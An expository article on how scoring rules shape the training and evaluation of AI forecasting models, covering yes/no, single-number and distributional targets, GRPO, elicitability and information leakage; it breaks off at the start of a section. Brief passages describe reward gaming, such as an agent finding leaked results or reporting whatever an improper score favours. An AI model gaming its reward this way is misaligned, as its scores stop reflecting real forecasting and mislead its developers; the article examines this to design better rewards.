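# Rewarding AI forecasting models for yes/no outcomes, single numbers or full distributions

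## Forecast targets, scoring rules and how a forecasting model is trained

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models, to predict events and quantities that nobody can observe yet, such as the winner of an election, a court's decision or next month's inflation. Once the outcome is known, developers can score the forecast against it. They use these scores to rank forecasting systems and to train models. In training, a model forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened, and the training procedure reinforces the reasoning that led to good scores. This pushes the model towards whichever forecasts score best, whether or not they match its actual estimates.

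The target of a forecast is the quantity that decides its score. It can be a yes/no outcome (whether an event happened), a single number (how close the forecast came) or a full distribution (how much probability the forecast gave to each possible value). Each target gives a forecaster different opportunities to play safe or to collect reward without forecasting any better.

### Writing, dating and resolving a question

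A forecasting question has to be precise enough that two strangers would later agree on the answer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, give a typical example: will US consumer prices rise at least 4.0% year over year in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report? The wording specifies the data series, the threshold, the publisher and the report. Once the bureau publishes the report, the question resolves, meaning a person or a program records 1 for yes or 0 for no. Researchers usually call yes/no questions like this one binary.

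The forecaster may use information only up to the cutoff date, and the answer becomes known on the resolution date. In that data set, the two dates are 7 to 90 days apart.

Waiting months for each answer would make training very slow, so developers use questions that have already resolved and hide everything after the cutoff. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) do this with two language models. The predictor, which is the model in training, receives only text with a timestamp at or before the cutoff. The resolver uses later news to record what happened. It has no access to the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but give the predictor nothing to exploit. Questions can also come from prediction markets. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions from Polymarket, picked a random date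 while each question was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

Later information can still reach the model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the inputs, such as a search result that includes later news, from leaks through the model's memory, when its training text contained the outcome. Developers guard against leaks through memory by choosing events that happened after the training text ends. Leaks through the inputs are harder to prevent. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for replaying resolved events as forecasting tests, records a question about a race in Monaco for which a race report was dated the last permitted day, although the official resolution came later.

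The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If "Will the minister resign before 2028?" has already resolved in 2026, the minister almost certainly resigned, and a data set of resolved questions will contain only the yes cases. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues therefore restricted their test set to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, measures how much information from after the cutoff can raise a forecasting agent's score. The agent had four safeguards against leaks: date filters on the search engine, a language model that screened the results, data tools that stopped at the cutoff, and a block on the web pages that settle the questions. An audit still found a leakage rate of 1.5%. When Murphy let the agent look past the cutoff, it scored nearly 6 points higher on a 100-point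 accuracy index than it did with the cutoff in force. Removing web search altogether had lowered its score by only 4.6 points. Leaks matter more when the model does its own searching during training, as in *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which uses more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions with layered filters. For testing, the public benchmark *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids the problem more cleanly by including only questions about events that have not yet happened when the forecasts are submitted.

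### One belief, three targets

Suppose a model is given all the information up to the cutoff and assigns a probability of 0.45 to next month's inflation being 2%, 0.35 to 3%, and 0.20 to 6%. Inflation can take many more values, but using three keeps the arithmetic short.

Asked "Will inflation be above 4%?", the model should answer 0.20, since only the 6% case counts as a yes.

If the model is asked for a single number, it has to give a point forecast. The most likely value is 2%. The median is 3%, since at least half the probability lies at or below that value and at least half at or above it. The average is 3.15%. All three are accurate summaries of the same probability distribution, and the scoring formula determines which has the best expected score.

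When asked for a distribution, the model gives all three values with their probabilities, which together form a predictive distribution. When a quantity can take many values, forecasters often describe the distribution by a few quantiles, such as the rate that inflation has a 10% chance of staying below.

Xu and colleagues treat the yes/no and the numerical question as "two readouts of one underlying forecasting problem". This fits the example well, because the belief stays the same and only the part of it that is scored changes.

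### Three scoring formulas

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, (p − y)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If inflation comes in at 3%, the answer to "above 4%?" is no, and the forecast of 0.20 scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. A forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

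The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is the maximum. The model gave 0.80 to "no", so it scores ln 0.80 = −0.22.

The two formulas differ most in how they treat a confident mistake. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.01 and it happens, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log score is −4.6. If the forecaster had said 0.001, the Brier score would rise only to 0.998, while the log score would fall to −6.9. The log score has no lower limit and is minus infinity when an event given a probability of zero happens. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 in their comparison of scoring rules.

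Both formulas are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting its true belief. For example, a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.20 and reports 0.20 has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 0.10 or 0.30 raises the expected score to 0.17, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for full distributions. It starts from the cumulative distribution, the probability that the forecast gives to inflation of x or less. In the example this is 0 below 2%, then 0.45 up to 3%, then 0.80 up to 6%, and 1 from there on. Say inflation comes in at 3%. A perfect forecast would have jumped from 0 to 1 at exactly that point. The model's forecast was 0.45 too high between 2% and 3%, and 0.20 too low between 3% and 6%. Squaring each gap, multiplying it by its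 width and adding up gives

0.45² × 1 + 0.20² × 3 = 0.2025 + 0.12 = 0.3225.

A lower CRPS is better. At any single threshold x, the squared gap is the Brier score for the question "above x?" At 4%, it is 0.04, as before. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it picks up differences that one yes/no question misses. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

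| Target | Report | Formula | Score if inflation is 3% | Score if inflation is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no outcome ("above 4%?") | 0.20 | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Yes/no outcome ("above 4%?") | 0.20 | Log score (higher is better) | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Single number | 3% (the median) | Absolute error (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Full distribution | 2%: 0.45; 3%: 0.35; 6%: 0.20 | CRPS (lower is better) | 0.32 | 2.12 |

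### Calibration, sharpness, hedging and gaming

A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events it gives a 20% chance should happen. Researchers commonly measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

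Good calibration alone does not make a good forecaster. In the scoring-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the 965 test questions resolved yes. A program that answered 0.285 to every question would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.204. The study's untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a calibration error of 0.110 but a better (lower) Brier score of 0.186, because it adjusted its probabilities to the facts of each question.

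Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. A forecast of 0.02 is sharper than one of 0.40, and a range of 2–3% is sharper than a range of 0–8%. Xu and colleagues, following the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, say forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows. Language models' forecasts have tended to be too sharp. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 numerical questions and asked for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained it 79.1% of the time.

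Hedging means reporting something safer or vaguer than one believes because doing so raises the reward. The 0.20 in the inflation example reflects the model's actual uncertainty, so it is not a hedge. If a trainer rewarded ranges only for containing the true value, however, the best range would run from minus infinity to plus infinity, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out. Their scoring formula therefore penalizes width. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the range.

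Gaming means raising the reward without forecasting better, and it doesn't have to involve the scoring formula. For example, if a search agent finds a report of the race it is supposed to predict, it will score almost perfectly, and training will reinforce the kind of search that found the report.

### Rollouts and group-relative training

A language model samples its text, so the same question produces different reasoning and a different answer each time. One such sample, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer, is a rollout. Group-relative training, which researchers know as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and its variants, compares rollouts on the same question with each other:

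1. The model receives a question and the permitted information, and writes several rollouts. The scoring-rule comparison used eight per question and *Future-as-Label* four.
2. A program reads the final probability from each rollout and scores it against the recorded outcome. An unreadable answer gets a fixed penalty, at least as bad as the worst readable one, so that failing to answer never pays.
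3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
4. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The reasoning earns nothing by itself. It gains or loses only through the number at the end.

Suppose four rollouts answer the question "above 4%?" with 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If inflation stays low and the answer is no, the rewards are −0.01, −0.04, −0.09 and −0.36. Subtracting their average of −0.125 gives advantages of +0.115, +0.085, +0.035 and −0.235. The most extreme answer, 0.10, gets the highest reward, although 0.20 was the right probability. Had the answer been yes, 0.60 would have had the highest reward by a wide margin. On a single question, the rollout closest to the outcome always gets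 the highest reward, and the right probability does best only on average over many questions. If such events happen 20% of the time, the average advantages are +0.035 for 0.10, +0.045 for 0.20, +0.035 for 0.30 and −0.115 for 0.60.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Rewards spread out more when the unlikely outcome happens, so this division weakens the penalty for overconfidence. In this example, it would give 0.10 a higher average advantage (0.43) than 0.20 (0.39). Turtel, Franklin and colleagues warned of this effect in 2025 and tested a version without the division. The later scoring-rule comparison also omitted the division.

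### Report, scored quantity and formula

The phrase "trained with the Brier score" specifies a formula, but not what the model reports or which part of the report the trainer scores, which are separate choices.

A model could report a full distribution for inflation while the trainer applies the Brier score only to the probability that inflation exceeds 4%. The target is then a yes/no outcome. A second model that gave 1% inflation a probability of 0.80 and 10% inflation a probability of 0.20 would earn the same reward as the model in the example. The trainer could also score a single-number report as yes/no, by giving a fixed reward if the number is within half a percentage point of the truth.

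The scoring formula can also change while the report and the target stay the same. Turtel and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same yes/no questions with five strictly proper formulas, and the trained models differed. For other kinds of report, Xu and colleagues list the usual formulas: CRPS for distributions, absolute or squared error for point forecasts, and, for quantiles, the pinball loss, which penalizes misses above and below at different rates.

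### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about level with the best human ones on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026) reports the newest tournament result, from December 1, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In another Metaculus contest, de Neufville (2026) found in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot held first place on August 20 and AI agents held five of the top ten spots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several systems level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not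 So Fast* disputes that claim because the human forecasts date from 2024, the superforecasters worked largely alone, and the AI systems may partly be copying market prices. The age of the human forecasts is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but it does not apply to Wilson's result, which uses new human forecasts. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models trail the specialised systems by about six months, and that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions ("if A happens, will B?").

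The ForecastBench result is based on yes/no questions, even when the quantity to predict is a number. Murphy describes the benchmark as using questions about whether series such as stock prices and economic statistics will be higher on a later date than they are today. If inflation stood at 2.5% today, the model in the running example would answer 0.55, and the scorer could not tell its 3% case from its 6% case. Qin and Andriushchenko built their numerical benchmark because existing ones mostly use yes/no or multiple-choice questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in the fall. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which draws its questions from a simulated strategy game, already pairs the two forms. For example, it pairs a question about whether a civilization's treasury will exceed a threshold at a later turn with one that requires five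 quantiles of the treasury's value.

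## What theory says each target can reveal

An ideal forecaster gives the report that maximizes its expected score under the scoring formula, and readers see only that report. Elicitation theory is the branch of statistics that studies which report that is. Real training algorithms can fall short of this ideal, but if a formula gives the wrong report the highest expected score, better training only brings the model closer to that report.

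### The best report under different rewards

In the inflation example, the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to 2% inflation, 0.35 to 3% and 0.20 to 6%. Suppose a trainer asks it for a single number. The table shows the model's expected reward for three possible reports under each of four reward rules.

| Reward | Report 2% | Report 3% | Report 3.15% | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (chance of a hit, higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 2% |
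| Absolute error (lower is better) | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 3% |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 3.55 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 3.15% |
| Percentage error (lower is better) | 25% | 33% | 37% | 2% |

Exact match pays only for hitting the right value, so the model should name the most likely one, 2%.

Under absolute error, the model's best forecast is 3%, the median. Raising the forecast slightly from 2% increases the error if inflation turns out to be 2% (probability 0.45) and reduces it by the same amount if inflation is 3% or 6% (probability 0.55), so the expected error falls. Above 3%, raising the forecast further increases the error with probability 0.80, so the expected error rises.

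Squaring the error makes big misses count for more, so the 6% case has more influence. The expected squared error of a report x is 2.23 + (x − 3.15)², where 2.23 is the variance of the distribution. No report can reduce the variance, so the model does best by reporting the mean, 3.15%.

Percentage error divides the miss by the outcome. A miss of one point is a 50% error if inflation is 2% but only a 17% error if it is 6%. The expected percentage error of a report x is

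0.45 × |x − 2|/2 + 0.35 × |x − 3|/3 + 0.20 × |x − 6|/6

= 0.225 × |x − 2| + 0.117 × |x − 3| + 0.033 × |x − 6|.

This is an expected absolute error in which each probability has been divided by its outcome. The resulting weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09. The best report is the median under these weights, which is 2%. The exact-match answer is also 2% here, but for a different reason.

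Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proves a general rule for scores multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. The best report is the same summary as before, but of a distribution with its probabilities multiplied by those weights. This matters to trainers who want to emphasize extreme outcomes. Counting months with inflation above 4% double raises the best report under squared error from 3.15% to 3.63%. Scoring only those months raises it to 6%, and the model should then forecast 6% every time it holds this belief.

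The same reasoning applies to the yes/no question "above 4%?", whose outcome is 1 with probability 0.20 and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the squared error on that outcome, so the best forecast is the mean, 0.20. If a trainer used the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome instead, the best forecast would be the median, which is 0 for every event with a probability below one half.

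A reward with a tolerance band can make a model's best report a value to which it assigns zero probability. Suppose the trainer gives a fixed reward for any number within half a percentage point of the truth. A report of 2.5% earns the reward whether inflation is 2% or 3%, so it succeeds with probability 0.80, against 0.45 for a report of 2%. The model should therefore report 2.5%, even though it gives that value no chance of being correct. In general, the best report is the middle of the one-point window that holds the most probability.

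### When the request and the score don't match

A simulation in Gneiting's paper shows how badly forecasters can be misjudged when the error measure doesn't match the target. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. The "statistician" knows how the prices are generated and reports the true mean each day. The "optimist" always says 5 and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. The statistician wins under squared error, with an average of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist wins narrowly under absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and by a factor of 18 under percentage error. The optimist wins when the error is a percentage of the forecast instead of the outcome.

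The statistician's knowledge is sound, but the mean is the wrong number to report under three of the four formulas. Gneiting adds a forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the best number for each formula. This forecaster's absolute error is 0.86, well below the pessimist's. For percentage error, the best number is practically zero, because a report of zero is never more than 100% off, while overshooting a tiny price can produce an error of thousands of percent. Companies nevertheless use percentage error widely. In three of the surveys Gneiting collects, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

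Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring formula in advance or naming the summary they should report and scoring it with a formula that fits. Asking a language model for its "best estimate" specifies neither the formula nor the summary.

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology ran into this problem with its temperature forecasts. According to Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, the bureau asked its meteorologists for a daily maximum without specifying the mean, the median or anything else. When it later wanted to compare them with an automated system, a team had to choose a formula. They started from what they thought the public would prefer:

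- five misses of 1°C over four perfect forecasts and a miss of 4°C
- a miss of 9°C and a perfect forecast over misses of 8°C and 4°C

Absolute error conflicts with the team's preference in the 1°C case, and squared error conflicts with it in the 9°C case. The team chose Huber loss, which agrees with both preferences. It squares errors up to a limit (3°C here) and increases in a straight line beyond it. The best report under Huber loss approaches the median as the limit shrinks and the mean as the limit grows. In the inflation example, a limit of 2.5 points makes the best report 3.06%. The bureau's meteorologists had been reporting numbers for years before this choice settled which number they should report.

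### Which summaries can be elicited

A summary of a distribution is elicitable if, under some scoring formula, reporting its true value is the only way to get the best expected score. Squared error elicits the mean, absolute error elicits the median, and the pinball loss elicits any other quantile. For the 90% quantile, the pinball loss is 0.9 times the gap between outcome and report when the outcome is above the report, and 0.1 times the gap when it is below. Raising the report therefore lowers the expected loss as long as the outcome has more than a 10% chance of being higher.

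The variance is not elicitable by itself. Suppose a scoring formula always gave the true variance the best expected score. If inflation is certain to be 2%, the variance is 0, so a report of 0 must score best. The same is true if inflation is certain to be 6%. Now suppose that 2% and 6% are equally likely. The expected score of any report is then the average of its scores in the two certain cases, so 0 is still the best report. But the true variance is now 4, so the formula rewards the wrong answer.

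The general condition comes from Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis, and *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives a short proof along the lines of this example. If an elicitable summary has the same value for two distributions, it must also have that value for any mixture of them. In technical terms, its level sets (the sets of distributions that share a value) must be convex. The mean meets this condition, because mixing two distributions with a mean of 3% gives another with a mean of 3%. Quantiles also meet it.

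The standard deviation fails in the same way as the variance, as does any other measure of spread that is zero when the outcome is certain and positive otherwise. If a developer asks a model only "how uncertain are you, in percentage points?", no scoring formula can make the honest answer the best one.

The way out is to ask for more. If the model reports a mean m and a variance v, a trainer can use the penalty

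(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)²,

where y is the outcome. The left-hand term is smallest on average when m is the true mean. The right-hand term compares y² with v + m², which is the mean of the squares that the report implies. In the example, the mean is 3.15 and the mean of the squares is 12.15, so the best v is 12.15 − 3.15² = 2.23. The variance fails alone but succeeds alongside the mean, because the pair contains the same information as two ordinary averages.

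Expected shortfall, which banks use to measure risk, is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Gneiting proved that it is not elicitable on its own. Frongillo and Kash conjectured that only summaries that convert into elicitable ones, as the variance does, could be elicited jointly with others. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) disproved this by showing that expected shortfall is elicitable together with the quantile where the tail begins. A forecaster can therefore be rewarded for an honest estimate of the average loss in the worst cases, provided that it also reports where those cases begin.

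Exact match elicits the most likely value, or mode, when there is a limited list of possible values, as in the inflation example. It fails for a quantity on a continuous scale, because the chance of an exact match is zero. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no other formula works for the mode of continuous distributions in general, as Fissler and Ziegel report in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2018). A tolerance band only approximates the mode.

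### Several formulas for the same summary

Osband's principle is a method for finding all the formulas that elicit a given summary. It starts from an expression whose average is zero exactly when the report is right. For the mean, this expression is x − y, the report minus the outcome. Any smooth penalty that elicits the mean must change with x at a rate of h(x) × (x − y), where h(x) is a positive weight the designer can choose.

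A constant weight gives squared error. A weight of 1/x² gives y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the report. This score suits a developer who wants to measure relative errors, as percentage error does, but still wants the model to report the mean. In the example, the best report under this score is 3.15%, not 2%.

Both formulas give the true mean the lowest expected penalty, but they can rank wrong reports differently. Say one model reports 2.5% and another 3.9%, when the true mean is 3.15%. The expected squared error is 2.65 for 2.5% and 2.79 for 3.9%, so the lower report wins. With the ratio formula, the expected penalties are 0.122 and 0.114, so the higher report wins. Fissler and Ziegel's 2018 paper explains when this can happen. If two reports are on the same side of the truth, any formula that elicits the summary will favour the closer one, under mild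 conditions. If they are on opposite sides, the ranking can depend on the formula. No real model reports exactly the right mean, so developers need to choose the formula with some care even after choosing the target.

### Ranges

The penalty on width that Qin and Andriushchenko use to rule out infinite ranges is a case of the interval score. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

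(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the penalty factor is 20. If the model raises the upper end slightly, each extra point of width always adds 1 to the loss, but subtracts 20 whenever the outcome is higher still. Widening the range therefore reduces the expected loss until the chance of a higher outcome has fallen to 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, and the interval score elicits these two quantiles.

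In the example, the best 90% range is 2–6%, with an expected penalty of 4. The range 2–3% is three points narrower, but the outcome would fall three points outside it with probability 0.20, so its expected penalty is 1 + 20 × 3 × 0.20 = 13. For a 50% range, the size of a miss is multiplied by 4 instead of 20, so 2–3% is the better choice, with an expected penalty of 3.4 compared with 4 for 2–6%.

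*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows a flaw in a simpler rule that some trainers might prefer, which is to make the ranges as narrow as possible while 95% of them contain the outcome. The paper compares three kinds of 95% range in a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a quantity that was much harder to predict at some times than at others.

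| Type of range | Share containing the outcome | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same long-run range every time | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

When uncertainty is highest, the narrowest ranges shrink to a single point, which almost certainly misses the outcome. They make up the lost coverage by being too wide when prediction is easy. This strategy would win under the simple rule. The interval score ranks it below reporting the quantiles the forecaster actually believes, because a miss in a hard case is usually large.

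A range still leaves out most of the distribution. The model would report the same 90% range of 2–6% if it gave an outcome of 6% a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.20.

### From one threshold to the whole distribution

As a formula, the sum of the Brier scores over all thresholds is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to inflation of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold, the expected Brier score is best when F(x) matches the model's belief. The sum is therefore best only when the whole curve does, which makes the CRPS strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

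If the model reports its belief honestly, its expected Brier score at any threshold x is F(x) × (1 − F(x)). That is 0.2475 between 2% and 3%, and 0.16 between 3% and 6%. Multiplying each score by the width of its interval and adding the results gives an expected CRPS of 0.2475 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 ≈ 0.73.

A yes/no question includes only one term of this sum, so "above 4%?" cannot distinguish the model from the rival that gives a probability of 0.80 to 1% inflation and 0.20 to 10% inflation. The table adds two other thresholds, assuming the original model is right.

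| Question | Original model's answer | Expected Brier score | Rival's answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5%? | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Above 4%? | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Above 8%? | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Scoring only the question "above 4%?" gives the rival model no signal that inflation of 10% won't happen, however many months the trainer scores. Under the CRPS, the rival's expected score is 1.65, more than twice as bad as the original model's 0.73. Adding more yes/no questions helps, but ten thresholds test only ten points on the curve and leave the rest unscored. An interval contract, which pays a fixed sum if inflation lands in a stated range, depends on the difference between two points on the curve, although what its market price reveals about traders' beliefs is an empirical question.

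Choosing thresholds therefore means choosing weights. A single yes/no question puts all the weight on one threshold, while the ordinary CRPS spreads it evenly over the whole scale. The threshold-weighted CRPS allows options in between by multiplying the Brier score at each threshold x by a weight w(x) before adding up the scores. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which compares an AI weather model with a conventional high-resolution one, gives the example of a weight of 1 above a chosen amount and 0 below. It also suggests smoothly varying weights for the temperatures at which aircraft ice up.

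If the trainer in the inflation example gives weight only to thresholds above 4%, the original model's expected score is 0.32 and the rival's is 0.48. The scores still differ because the rival's 10% case is above 4%. The weighted score no longer depends on how a model divides its probability among values below 4%, so it is proper but not strictly proper. If every threshold keeps some weight, the score is strictly proper again.

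Weighting thresholds is much safer than weighting outcomes, though a trainer might describe either as "putting more weight on extremes". Counting months of high inflation double pushes the best forecast upwards, as shown above. If the trainer instead doubles the weight on thresholds above 4%, the honest forecast is still the best one, and the only change is a larger penalty for errors at those thresholds.

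There are two other ways of writing the CRPS, both useful in practice. It is also the pinball loss summed over all quantile levels (with a constant factor), as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) sets out, so a handful of quantiles gives a rough version of it. And for a forecast in the form of random draws it is

average distance between a draw and the outcome − ½ × average distance between two draws.

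If inflation is 3%, this gives 1.05 − 0.73 = 0.32 in the example, the same as before. The subtracted term gives the model a reason to report its real spread. Without it, the penalty would be the average distance to the outcome, and the model would do best by putting all its probability on the median. Its expected penalty would then be 1.05, compared with 1.46 for reporting its real distribution.

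### The log score and the CRPS

The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, or on the probability density there for a continuous quantity. If inflation is 3%, the original model gets the same log score, −1.05, as a second model that also gave 3% a probability of 0.35 but put the remaining 0.65 on 10%. The CRPS is 0.32 for the original model and 2.96 for the second, because the second put most of its probability seven percentage points from the outcome.

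Statisticians have disagreed about whether a score should give credit for probability placed close to the true value. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's argument that, in judging a scientist's conclusions, only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should count. Bernardo also proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score of this kind. Atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that give credit for being close. Their argument seems stronger for inflation, rainfall or any other quantity whose size affects how people act. It is much weaker where outcomes have no natural order, such as the winner of an election with five candidates.

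Rewarding the model with the probability it gave to the outcome, rather than the logarithm of that probability, is improper. In the inflation example, the honest report scores 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365 on average, while putting all the probability on 2% scores 0.45.

The log score penalizes forecasts that exclude what happens much more heavily than the CRPS does. If inflation comes in at 5%, to which the model gave no probability, its log score is minus infinity and its CRPS is 1.52. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the CRPS as more robust for this kind of reason. But this robustness is a drawback when rare disasters matter, since a model can leave them out with little penalty.

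The log score can also go wrong when a model reports a probability density for a quantity that takes only certain values. Official inflation figures, for example, are rounded to one decimal place. If a model squeezes its probability for 3.0% from a band 0.1 points wide into one 0.001 points wide, the density there becomes 100 times higher. When the published figure is 3.0%, the model's log score rises by ln 100, or about 4.6, even though its forecast is no more informative. If it does this for every possible figure, it gains that much every time. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005. Organizers can avoid it by scoring probabilities for the permitted values instead of densities, or by using the CRPS.

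Even for a yes/no question, the scoring formula involves a choice of weights. People might each take a precaution if the probability of an event exceeds some personal cutoff q, and suffer a loss when a forecast puts them on the wrong side of it. Every proper score for yes/no questions is a weighted sum of these losses over different values of q. The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, while the log score gives them a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as high at a cutoff of 1% as at 50%. The log score is therefore the natural choice when it matters whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%.

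Gneiting and Raftery tested how much these differences matter in practice by comparing several scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too close together, with a typical error 1.55 times the typical spread. They turned each set of runs into a bell curve and looked for the widening factor that gave the best average score.

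| Score | Best widening factor |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| Spherical score (proper) | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score (proper) | 2.18 |
| Log score | 2.41 |
| Density at the outcome (improper) | 0.05 |
| Probability within 1 millibar of the outcome (improper) | 0.02 |

The improper scores favour a curve so narrow that it is almost a single number. The four proper scores all favour widening, but the log score's best curve is about 50% wider than the CRPS's. All four would have had the same best curve, given enough data, if a bell curve widened by some fixed factor had been exactly right. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) make the general point that all strictly proper scores rank the perfect forecaster first but can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. They advise choosing a score that suits the application.

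### Sharpness subject to calibration

A single-number forecast has no spread, so it cannot show overconfidence or vagueness. Gneiting and colleagues argue that probabilistic forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, meaning that among equally well-calibrated forecasts, the most concentrated is the most useful.

A simulation with four forecasters and 10,000 rounds illustrates this. In each round, the computer draws a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, then draws an outcome from a bell curve centred on μ. The ideal forecaster knows μ and reports exactly that curve. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always reports the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but blends the right curve with a copy shifted up or down at random. The fourth forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, passes each question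 to one of three students. One student forecasts too high, one too low and one too vaguely.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 90% ranges | Average width of 90% ranges | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters have 90% ranges that contain the outcome about 90% of the time. They also pass the standard calibration test for distributions, which records the probability each forecast gave to values at or below the outcome and checks that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer who looked only at calibration would have no reason to prefer the ideal forecaster to one that ignores the weather. But the forecasters differ in the width of their ranges, and the CRPS and the log score both rank them in the same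 order as the widths.

One weakness of the principle is that "calibrated" can mean several things. Gneiting and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of calibration for distributions and show that a forecaster can satisfy any one of them and still be sharper than the ideal forecaster. They conjecture but do not prove that a sufficiently strict version of calibration would prevent this.

The inflation example shows how this can happen. Imagine a forecaster that picks a value at random each month and declares it certain, choosing 2% in 45% of months, 3% in 35% and 6% in 20%. Suppose these are also the true probabilities every month. Over many months, its forecasts on average match the distribution of outcomes exactly, which is "marginal" calibration, one of the three kinds. They are also as sharp as forecasts can be, yet they are worthless. A trainer who rewarded sharpness together with marginal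 calibration would prefer them to the honest distribution. A trainer who used the CRPS, where lower is better, would not, since the random forecaster's expected score is 1.46, exactly twice the honest forecaster's 0.73.

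## When theory says honest forecasts stop paying

A strictly proper score makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecaster's reward is the score itself and the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Developers often alter the reward to keep training stable, and contests award a prize instead of the score. Some forecasts also influence the markets or policies they are about. Some of these changes affect yes/no forecasts more than forecasts of single numbers or full distributions, while others affect them less.

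### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless, but standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division changes the best report because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

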